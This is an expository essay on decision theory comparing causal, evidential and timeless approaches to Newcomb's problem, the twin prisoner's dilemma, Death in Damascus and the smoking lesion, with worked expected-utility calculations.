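# Superrationality and cooperation with future agents in timeless and causal decision theory

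## Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Most of its cases concern acts that change things, such as carrying an umbrella to stay dry or studying to make a pass more likely. In a smaller and stranger group of cases, your choice is correlated with someone else's although neither of you can influence the other. The other party may be an exact copy of you in another room, a person who has already predicted what you will do, or an agent who does not yet exist.

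Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by its effects, think it irrational to sacrifice anything for such a party's cooperation. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by how good the news would be that they had done it, think it is sometimes rational. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter agrees with them, based on "superrationality", his term for reasoning that takes into account that equally rational players in a symmetric game will reach the same answer. Defenders of a newer family of theories, which includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010, also agree. The differences between their reasons are clearest in two puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

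All the theories compare options by expected utility, which is the value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an act A and the possible states of the world S,

EU(A) = sum over S of P(S if A) × U(A and S).

The disagreement is over P(S if A), the probability of a state "if" you act in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example of why the "if" matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing.

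The student was relying on dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Not studying dominates studying in this sense, but it is still bad advice because the state depends on what he chooses. Everyone therefore agrees that an appeal to dominance is safe only when the states do not depend on the act, but they disagree about which kind of dependence makes it unsafe.

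### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asked readers to imagine a being "in whose power to predict your choices you have enormous confidence". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor's accuracy as a number, and their version is as follows.

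You face two boxes. One is clear and contains $1,000, and the other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or take both. Before you choose, a predictor has forecast your choice and acted on her forecast. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has been right 99% of the time, and she has now gone away.

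| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out some conditions of Newcomb's problem that usually go unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can alter the contents once the boxes are in place. You have ample time to think after that point, because if all your thinking came before the prediction, it might cause the prediction, and there would be no puzzle.

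The argument for taking both boxes is dominance. If the closed box is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way you are $1,000 better off, and since the predictor has left, nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

The argument for taking only the closed box is based on the probability that it is full given each choice. If you take one box, that probability is 99%, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If you take both, the probability is 1%, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000.

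Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) after it ran a column on the problem argued that dominance does not apply here, for the same reason that it failed the student. The dominance argument assumes that the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, they wrote, and "the million is in the box" plainly is not. They were right about the probabilities. But a defender of two boxes can answer that dominance failed the student because studying *causes* passing, whereas taking one box does not cause the million to be there. The student's example fits both explanations, since studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it, while taking one box is only evidence that the million is there.

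Each theory now has its own way to fill in P(S if A):

- Under causal decision theory, it is the probability that S would hold if you did A, counting only what A can influence, so the chance that the box is full is the same whichever way you choose.
- Under evidential decision theory, it is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, so the chance is 99% if you take one box and 1% if you take both.
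- Under timeless decision theory and its relatives, it is the probability of S on the supposition that the computation behind your choice yields A wherever anyone runs or models it, the predictor's model of you included.

On these numbers the evidential and timeless views both favour one box, and the causal view favours two.

Philosophers remain divided over whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. In 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the latest large survey of the profession (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one, while the remaining 30% or so were undecided or held some other view (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. In departments comparable to those in the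 first survey, in 2009, the balance had barely changed.

Specialists are less divided. In the breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The group is small, and the result is hard to interpret. Long study of the problem may reveal the force of the causal argument, or people who already find that argument compelling may be more likely to take up decision theory. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their figures as a guide to the truth. Laypeople seem to lean the other way. Slate reported that readers who wrote in to the magazine in the 1970s favoured one box by about five to two, though they were not a random sample.

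### The prisoner's dilemma and its twin version

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms must each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other person does, you gain $1,000 by defecting, so defection dominates. But if both people reason this way, each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would each get if both cooperated.

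Many people feel at once that they would cooperate, but the puzzle rules out some reasons for doing so. The dollar figures stand for everything the players value, so they already include concern for the other person. The players also meet only once and have no contact before or after. In repeated play, someone who defects today gains $1,000, but if this provokes the other player into defecting tomorrow, they lose $999,000 by getting $1,000 in that round instead of $1 million. A good reputation can bring similar benefits. Cooperation then has good *effects*, and a causal decision theorist can recommend it as readily as anyone else. (If both players know which round is the last, that round is a one-shot game again.) Neal restricts Newcomb's problem in the same way. Only the money from a single episode counts, and you have no wish to influence later predictions or to enrich later participants.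 Without this restriction, you might take one box just to look like a one-boxer in later episodes.

This leaves little reason to cooperate in an ordinary one-shot dilemma, but the twin version provides some. Suppose that the other player is your psychological twin, that you both reason in the same way from the same considerations, and that you both know it. You still cannot affect what she does, yet it is very hard to believe that one of you will cooperate and the other defect. If the likeness is perfect, the outcomes in which one player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets $0 will not happen. You will each get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate or $1,000 if you both defect.

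A causal decision theorist still defects, and so does her twin. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent instead considers how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude, given that it will conclude the same way in both rooms, and she cooperates. An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, for the simpler reason that her cooperation would be excellent evidence that her twin cooperates.

### Lewis's argument that the two are one problem

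In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argues that the two puzzles have the same underlying structure. He begins by retelling the dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner can take a clear box containing $1,000. If he leaves it, he gets nothing for doing so, but his partner receives $1 million. These rules give exactly the payoffs above, and for each prisoner they amount to three facts: he can have $1,000 if he wants it; he may also get $1 million, but nothing he does now affects whether he will; and he gets the million if and only if his partner leaves his own $1,000.

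The first two facts hold word for word in Newcomb's problem. Only the last one differs, since there the million depends on a prediction that you will leave the thousand. Lewis closes this gap in steps:

1. The prediction need not come in advance. What matters is that your choice has no effect on it, and making it early is just one way to secure that.
2. Nobody needs to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result *could* justify one, even if the machine that fills the box is fully automatic.
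3. A very good process of this kind is simulation: make a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation, and see what it does.
4. The replica can be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it need not be a perfect match. The easiest one to come by is another person in the same situation, such as your fellow prisoner.

With the fourth step, "the predictor expects you to leave the thousand" has become "your partner leaves the thousand". The parts then line up like this:

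| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| The sure gain | $1,000 in the clear box | $1,000 extra for defecting |
| Declining it | Taking one box | Cooperating |
| Accepting it | Taking both boxes | Defecting |
| What the million depends on | The predictor's forecast | The twin's choice |
| Why that matches your choice | She has an accurate picture of you | She reasons as you do |
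| Your influence over it | None | None |

Evidential and causal decision theory conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, so the problem doesn't need the science-fiction being of the original story. Let *p* be your confidence that the forecast, or your twin's choice, agrees with your own choice, whichever you make. Under conditional probabilities, declining the thousand is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and accepting it is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal when *p* = 0.5005, and above that figure declining is better. At *p* = 0.51, for example, declining is worth $510,000 and accepting is worth $491,000.

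The general threshold in Lewis is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. (If your confidence differs between the two choices, you use the average.) The threshold of 0.5005 is low because $1,000 is small relative to $1 million. With a large prize of only $2,000, *r* would be 0.5 and the threshold 0.75, which is high if the other player is a stranger. Below the threshold, the theories agree that everyone should defect. Causal decision theory has no threshold because *p* does not enter its calculation. Accepting the thousand is worth exactly $1,000 more at any level of reliability.

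However, Neal requires that *p*, your confidence in the match, stay the same given everything you know about yourself, including the inclination you feel as you deliberate. A predictor's success rate among people in general is therefore not enough to establish *p*. If you know something about yourself that is relevant to your choice and that the predictor missed, your confidence may differ from the published 99%.

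If Lewis is right, anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. Anyone who defects even against a twin should take both boxes, and Lewis himself endorsed both choices. His argument therefore doesn't help us choose between the theories, but it makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss. Some people consider the problem too bizarre to have intuitions about, and Lewis replied that prisoner's dilemmas are all too common in real life.

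It is less certain that common prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, has argued that none of the real-life cases proposed so far qualifies, and has challenged his opponents to describe one in which a rational person would have the required conditional probabilities. Neal tries to do this for Newcomb's problem itself, using predictors who exploit ordinary statistical patterns. But he holds that the prisoner's dilemma is closer to an "impersonal" variant of the problem, in which the case for the causal answer is easier to see. These doubts apply mostly to partners who are only somewhat alike. The twin version stipulates that the partners are alike, so its match with Newcomb's problem seems to me hard to deny.

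## Causal decision theory and the case for defecting

The case for taking both boxes, and for defecting against a twin, starts from the difference between making something happen and finding out that it has happened. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers will then get cancer more often than other people. But a woman who enjoys smoking and knows all this has no reason to stop, because stopping would make her feel better about her chances without changing whether she has the gene.

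Evidential decision theorists seem to have to count the correlation as a reason not to smoke. Lewis accused them of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Levinstein repeat the charge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017). The causal alternative, as Gallow puts it in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, is to "do your best to improve the world in which you find yourself". James Joyce, one of the theory's main defenders, says this holds even when a good act is a sign of something bad that it does not cause, so he would let the woman smoke (Joyce 2009).

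### Acts as interventions

Turning this into a theory requires specifying which probabilities count as causal. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from what people ask before a major decision, which is what would happen if they did this or that. They weight each outcome by the probability of a sentence of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested the idea in a 1972 letter to Lewis.

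A deliberating agent should evaluate these "if" sentences by holding her actual circumstances fixed and asking what her act would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake to avoid with someone at the edge of a cliff who reasons that she would never jump without a parachute, so if she were to jump, she would have one. She has reasoned backwards from the act to the circumstances that would have led to it.

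One can make the same mistake in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis observes that one-boxers are moved by the thought that if they take one box, they will be millionaires. Two-boxers are moved by the thought that if they took only one, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. A two-boxer can accept both thoughts but deny that the first is a reason to leave the $1,000, because it compares people whose boxes have different contents, whereas the second compares two things she can do with the boxes in front of her.

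The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do operator" makes the distinction precise. You draw a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. In the smoking example, one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer. If you *observe* that someone smokes, you can reason back up the first arrow to the gene and then down the second to cancer, so your estimate of her risk rises. To work out what happens if you *make* her smoke, you

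1. cut every arrow that leads into smoking,
2. set smoking to "yes" by hand,
3. let only the things downstream of smoking change.

Nothing in this example is downstream of smoking, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) is simply P(cancer), although P(cancer | smoke) is higher. A causal decision theorist treats her own act as this kind of intervention, and her expected utility is

EU(A) = sum over S of P(S | do(A)) × U(A and S).

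The philosopher Brian Skyrms and Lewis each found a way to do without "if" sentences. They had a reason to want one. If you never toss a coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads, and then the sentence has no probability to use. Skyrms sorts the world into factors you can influence and factors you can't. You first work out how good the act would be under each possible arrangement, K, of the things outside your influence, and then you average over the arrangements according to how likely you think each one is:

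EU(A) = sum over K of P(K) × (expected utility of A if K holds).

Lewis's version has the same form. His K's, which Joyce also uses, are "dependency hypotheses", complete accounts of how the things you care about depend on what you do now. The formula is causal because P(K) is not conditional on the act A. You can be unsure what the world is like, but you can't treat your own act as evidence about it. According to Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the versions differ mainly over how much is settled about what would happen if you acted otherwise. Those differences don't matter in Newcomb's problem.

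### Why the probability does not matter

In the diagram for Newcomb's problem, your character has one arrow leading to the predictor's forecast, and from there to the contents of the box, and another leading to your choice. To evaluate a choice, you cut the arrow that leads into it. The box is on the other branch, so it stays as it is. Call your probability that it is full *q*. Then

- taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000
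- taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

If *q* is 0.99, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both. If *q* is 0.01, they are $10,000 and $11,000. The gap is $1,000 whatever the value of *q*. Here *q* is your current probability that the predictor expected you to take one box, not her accuracy, and it may well fall as you feel yourself leaning towards taking both. That would be bad news, but it would not be a reason to lean towards one box, since taking both would still be worth $1,000 more.

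The same calculation applies to the twin dilemma, with *q* as the probability that your twin cooperates. Lewis holds that defecting is rational even if the two prisoners are certain they will decide alike.

The philosopher Howard Sobel argued that the case for taking both boxes holds even when the predictor is perfect. Someone who takes one box is then sure to get $1,000,000, but she would still have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Many people can follow the argument for a fallible predictor but hesitate when the predictor is perfect, because the choice then seems to be just between $1,000,000 and $1,000. One may also wonder whether an agent whose choice is so predictable has a choice at all. Joyce answers that a person who regards herself as free needn't base her beliefs about what she will do on the evidence that others used to predict it, because her decision is itself new evidence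 about her act.

Two twins who follow causal decision theory get $1,000 each, even though they foresee this and know that two cooperators would have got a million each. Lewis answered the taunt that one-boxers end up richer by saying that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". A causal twin can say the same, because whether she got the million depended on her twin's choice.

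Some recent defences of causal decision theory do not rely on intuitions about boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Andrew Bacon's 2022 result that only someone who follows causal decision theory maximises the expectation of *actual* value, and Nielsen's 2024 result that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Roughly, an agent respects the value of information if she never has a reason to turn down free evidence before deciding. Bacon's argument assumes that the expectation of actual value should guide action, and a committed one-boxer is likely to dispute that assumption.

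### How causal agents come to cooperate

Causal agents still cooperate when cooperating has good enough effects, as it can in repeated play. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses Lewis's equivalence to apply this to Newcomb's problem: a player should take both boxes in a single game but only one if the game repeats an indefinite number of times. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever. If each round has a chance *d* of being followed by another, you can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) further rounds, and with the usual payoffs cooperating is the better choice once *d* is above one in a thousand.

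Reputation extends this to later players who have heard how you behaved, and a contract works even without a later round. If a court will fine defectors $1,001, defecting no longer pays, whatever the other party does. A causal agent can use all these devices with people who come after her, because her actions can affect the future. She can leave a record, sign an agreement that binds her heirs, or give something now in return for later payment. She will not repay someone who has already acted on a prediction of her conduct if repaying has no further effects.

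A causal agent may also cooperate out of concern for others. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz emphasizes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of functional decision theory, which is a successor to timeless decision theory. In Schwarz's version of the dilemma, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she counts their total years. When the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so a causal agent who cares this much stays silent.

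With the dollar payoffs used so far, far less concern is enough. If you value each dollar your twin receives at more than a tenth of a cent, cooperating is better for you whatever she does. Schwarz concludes that someone who wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours could build a causal one that cares what happens to others. (A strong sense of pride would similarly protect it from blackmail.)

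This is a good answer to the worry that causal agents would do badly in practice, but not to the original puzzle, in which the payoffs already include everything the players value. Once Twinky counts her clone's years as her own, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz also grants that the caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but replies that such situations practically never arise.

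### Binding oneself before the prediction

Suppose a predictor will scan a causal agent's brain on Friday and offer her the boxes on Saturday. On Thursday she can still affect what the scan will show. If she could bind herself to take only the opaque box, the predictor would see that and fill it. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers can expect $979,000 more than two-boxers, so on Thursday she would pay up to that much to bind herself. By Saturday the scan is over and the binding only costs her the $1,000 in the clear box, so she would pay almost that much to be free of it.

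Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that few people regard this reversal as a strong objection. The agent lost her influence over the box on Friday, which justifies the reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a gentler form of binding, in which you cultivate a disposition to take one box and later act on it freely. A causal decision theorist can say that acquiring the disposition was rational but the act it leads to is irrational. She can also admit that someone who arrives at the boxes as a two-boxer prepared badly. She claims only that taking both boxes is rational for that person now.

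Self-binding has a limit even when the agent can permanently rewrite how she decides. Her successor would take one box only from predictors whose evidence dates from after the rewrite, because the rewrite affects only those forecasts. It would take both boxes from a predictor who looked earlier. Likewise, it would cooperate with a copy made after the rewrite, which inherits the new rule, but defect against a twin made the day before. The successor would therefore treat two equally accurate predictors offering identical boxes differently if one gathered its evidence before the rewrite and the other after.

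Oesterheld and Conitzer show that following the policy you *would* have chosen earlier, without actually binding yourself to it, gives awkward results if "earlier" means before the first decision in the story. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and the scan and the boxes follow as before. Your first decision now comes before the scan, so the policy you would have chosen on Thursday is to take one box. Without the peppermint, your first decision comes after the scan, so you take both. It is hard to see why a decision about a peppermint should change how many boxes a causal decision theorist takes.

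In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Sjölander quantifies how much the timing matters. The paper represents decision problems as systems of equations, one for each variable, giving its value in terms of its causes. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant, which is the do operator in another form. Sjölander then adds a variable for the decision theory the agent follows, making it possible to ask how people would fare on average if a policymaker could get everyone to adopt a given theory, for instance through education.

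Sjölander proves two results on this measure, assuming that people's beliefs are correct where their theory relies on them and that a theory affects people's payoffs only through what they do. The first is that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory. The second is that a third theory, Sjölander's personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. Personal agents each maximise their *own* payoff under intervention, whereas Sjölander's causal agents maximise the average over the population. If smoking is good for 70% of people and bad for the rest, causal agents all smoke and 70% of them do well, while personal agents smoke only if it is good for them, so they all do well. Part of this advantage comes from how Sjölander defines the theories, and Sjölander suspects that some authors had the personal version in mind.

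In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails, because a predictor may detect which theory you follow. Let *x* be the small prize, *z* the large one, and Δ how much adopting causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the chance that the predictor expects you to take both boxes. Adopting causal decision theory gains you *x* for certain and loses you *z* × Δ on average, so you do better only if Δ is below *x*/*z*. With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 0.001. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, and your theory affects none of them, Δ is zero and you do better with causal decision theory, but you almost certainly do worse with it if the predictor reads your brain activity.

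A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The measure ranks theories by the effects of instilling them on Thursday, before the prediction, and does not determine what to do on Saturday. Sjölander's agents also act independently, so the result does not extend to twins.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem it didn't matter that *q* might change as you made up your mind, because taking both boxes was better at every value. The change causes trouble in problems where no option is better at every value. The best known is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper adapted from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment was always for Aleppo. Death works from a book written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the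 city he is in.

Soares and Levinstein give a numerical example. You value your life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. Suppose you are at first 90% sure that you will stay in Damascus, and so 90% sure that Death will be there. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000, or $100, and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1, or $899, so you should flee. But as you become more inclined to flee, you become more confident that Death is in Aleppo and staying starts to look better, so whichever city you choose, you wish you had chosen the other.

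Causal decision theorists have mostly answered by looking more closely at deliberation, using a model that Skyrms developed. Under Joyce's principle of "Full Information", quoted in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, you should act on your assessment of the options only once it takes in all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause. Your first assessment is itself such evidence, because it is evidence about what you are likely to do and hence about where Death is. So you revise your beliefs, assess the options again, and repeat. The process settles when the options look equally good, which here means a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing, with the slight imbalance due to the $1 fare.

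Philosophers disagree about what you should then do. Joyce thinks you may pick either city. You will regret the choice, but *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2012) argues that a choice can be rational even if you know you will regret it. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius counts the regret against the choice, and Soares and Levinstein read him as thinking that the theory settles only what you should believe. Another approach looks for "ratifiable" options, which still look best when you assume you will take them. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Neither city is ratifiable, but tossing a coin is, provided that Death can't foresee how it lands.

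In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death can foresee which city the agent will choose. Their causal agent knows this, yet at the end of her deliberation she still values each city at $499.50. This valuation is strange, even though the practical loss is small. Nobody escapes this Death, so only the $1 fare is at stake, and the agent wastes it about half the time. Schwarz raises a different difficulty for the deliberative reply. Suppose Death is right only 60% of the time, but his sister is watching and will strike you down at once if you end up undecided. You had better pick a city, but neither choice is ratifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts such cases as an open problem for causal decision theory and for any other theory on which an option can be evidence about its own outcome.

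### Extracting money from a causal agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how a seller can make money from this kind of instability. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her predictions are 75% accurate.

If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so he can expect to lose 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1) and should keep his dollar. But a causal buyer does not treat his purchase as evidence about the contents. He assigns probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂, which add up to 1, to the seller having predicted that he would buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box is full if she predicted "nothing" or "second", so its probability of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For the second box it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at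 least one of the boxes has a probability of one half or more. He expects to gain at least 50 cents (0.5 × $3 − $1) by buying that box, so he buys it.

One more step makes the loss certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, to lose 25 cents on average from that purchase. So he pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so unlike in Newcomb's problem, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify the change in his view.

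A causal agent would have to be completely unpredictable to avoid being exploited. A seller who is right 55% of the time can still profit by putting in between $2 and about $2.22 instead of $3. People are not that random, even when they would benefit from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer who is a deterministic computer program cannot surprise a seller who has read its code. Tossing a coin would help, but a seller who sees the buyer reach for one can empty both boxes.

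Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that causal decision theory, properly understood, recommends buying a box. The argument above uses the buyer's probabilities from before he deliberates. Schwarz prefers a version on which an option must look best at the time of choice, and by then a buyer who has settled on a box expects it to be empty. On this version, the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he has an even chance of picking the full box and makes 50 cents on average, while an evidential agent gets nothing. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying, though he could also understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance in this case.

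This reply seems right about the careless version of the theory, which Death in Damascus had already put in doubt. It is weaker when the seller can foresee everything, because "intuitively better" is not a rule that a causal agent could follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves offer one such rule, in which the buyer admits that he has no single probability for the contents and judges each option by the least favourable probability he takes seriously. For each box, at least one of those probabilities makes it likely to be empty, so he buys neither. He still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better under every probability he considers, and he defects against his twin for the same reason.

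## Evidential decision theory and the case for one-boxing

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory, which judges acts by their value as news, its standard form in 1965. Jeffrey put acts and everything else on a single scale of desirability, so "it will rain tomorrow" and "I will take one box" each have a value, which is an average over the ways the statement could turn out true. If exactly one of the states S must hold, the rule in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* comes to

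EU(A) = sum over S of P(S | A) × U(A and S).

Here P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A). To apply the formula, an agent needs only her beliefs and desires, whereas a causal theorist must also work out what depends causally on what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey left causation out to keep the theory simple. Others avoided it because nobody had defined it in terms of things we can observe.

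With a 99% accurate predictor, this rule gives the expected values worked out earlier for Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, whom Neal quotes, defend one-boxing on the grounds that people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.

Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the closed box would hope you take both boxes whatever she saw, so you should do what you know she would advise. The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument in which the predictor relies on a gene with a one-box variant and a two-box variant, and a test can tell you which you have. He argues that once you know the result, you should take both boxes whichever variant you have, and concludes that you should also take both without the test.

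Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because your choice is evidence about what is in the box before the test but not after it. An evidentialist who knows her variant takes both boxes, as she does when she can see the million, and Ahmed finds nothing wrong with her choosing differently before and after the test.

This reply is consistent, but it can lead an evidentialist to avoid free information. Suppose you initially think the two variants are equally likely. If you take the test, you will then take both boxes and get $501,000 on average. If you skip it and take one box, you can expect $990,000. An evidentialist would therefore turn down a free test and even pay up to $489,000 to avoid one, although the result could not change what is in the box.

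### Cooperating without influence

An evidentialist cooperates with her twin without believing that her choice influences the twin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to tossing a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, you should be more confident that the second will too, even though the first doesn't affect it. The twin's choice is like another toss of the same coin, except that the two results almost always match.

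With a threshold of 0.5005, this reasoning needs only a slight likeness between the players, and Neal works out what could supply it. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, face the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. All Alice knows about Sue is that they come from the same population, and all she knows about this population is that half of the *n* members she has watched face the dilemma cooperated. Her own choice is one more observation. If she cooperates, her probability that Sue does too rises from one half by 1/(2*n* + 2), and if she defects, it falls by the same amount. Cooperating therefore puts her probability above the threshold if *n* is below about 1,000, and in that case she should cooperate. If she knew the exact rate of cooperation, her choice would give her no evidence about Sue's, and she should defect.

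Some people will find this an attractive basis for cooperation between strangers, and evidential cooperation in large worlds extends it to agents too distant to interact with. Others will find it odd that Alice should give up $1,000 because of one data point that she produces herself. Neal agrees with them and thinks she should defect.

### The smoking lesion

The usual objection to evidential decision theory is the smoking case from the previous section, which philosophers call the smoking lesion problem. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

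Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The figures are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, with refraining worth $990,000 and smoking worth $11,000. The evidentialist therefore seems bound to refrain, but Neal knows of nobody who thinks the agent should. Another puzzle, XOR blackmail, is also used to accuse evidentialists of managing the news.

Gibbard and Harper concluded that nobody can consistently both smoke and take one box. In both problems, something your act can't affect determines whether you get the million, and you then choose whether to accept a sure $1,000. On this view, an evidentialist who wants to keep the million in Newcomb's problem must also give up smoking.

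### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended the theory by looking at how the lesion makes people smoke. Suppose it works by giving them a craving, or "tickle", for cigarettes. An agent who notices the craving can infer that she has the lesion before she decides anything. Her chance of surviving is now 1% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining is worth $10,000, and she smokes. In symbols,

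P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving).

The craving "screens off" smoking from cancer. Smokers in general still get cancer more often, but her craving was already evidence that she was at higher risk, and her decision adds no further evidence.

The defence assumes that people know their own desires. Lewis and Pollock objected that some people don't, and that a decision theory should guide them well too. But the story is hard to follow if the agent can't tell whether she wants to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares add that smoking and the lesion would not be correlated in a population of evidentialists who all refrain. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, even though they reject evidential decision theory.

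Another objection is that the tickle defence gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Neal doubts that people who say "smoke" are thinking about cravings at all. They may simply see that smoking doesn't cause the cancer, in which case the defence reconstructs their reasoning after the fact with the causation removed. Sobel made much the same criticism. An evidentialist can reply that her theory has to give good advice, not describe how people reach their intuitions. The smoking lesion is therefore a weak objection to evidential decision theory for agents who know what they want.

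### Whether the defence removes the reason to take one box

Eells thought that evidential decision theory favours taking both of Newcomb's boxes. The predictor must have relied on something that also leads to your choice, and if you are rational, this will be your beliefs and desires. Since you already know what those are, you learn nothing more about the prediction from your choice. The opaque box is therefore equally likely to be full whichever way you choose, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be ratifiable also favours taking both, though he changed his mind about the problem several times.

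Evidentialists who take one box therefore need to explain why the tickle defence works for smoking but not for prediction. Ahmed answers, for the prisoner's dilemma, that two players may share a way of *deliberating*. You can know what you want, what you believe and even which way you are leaning, and still not know where your reasoning will end until you decide. Before then, either decision would be evidence about your partner's, because she reasons in the same way. The same holds for a predictor who has modelled your reasoning.

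To meet objections of this kind, Eells developed a version of the defence in which the agent keeps taking account of her changing inclinations as she deliberates. Simon Huttegger worked out this approach for Newcomb's problem in 2023. It can bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement, but they may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. A predictor who can foresee a conclusion she hasn't yet reached seems to know more than she does. The agent can therefore smoke and take one box on evidential grounds, provided that the lesion works through a craving she can notice and the predictor relies on reasoning she hasn't finished.

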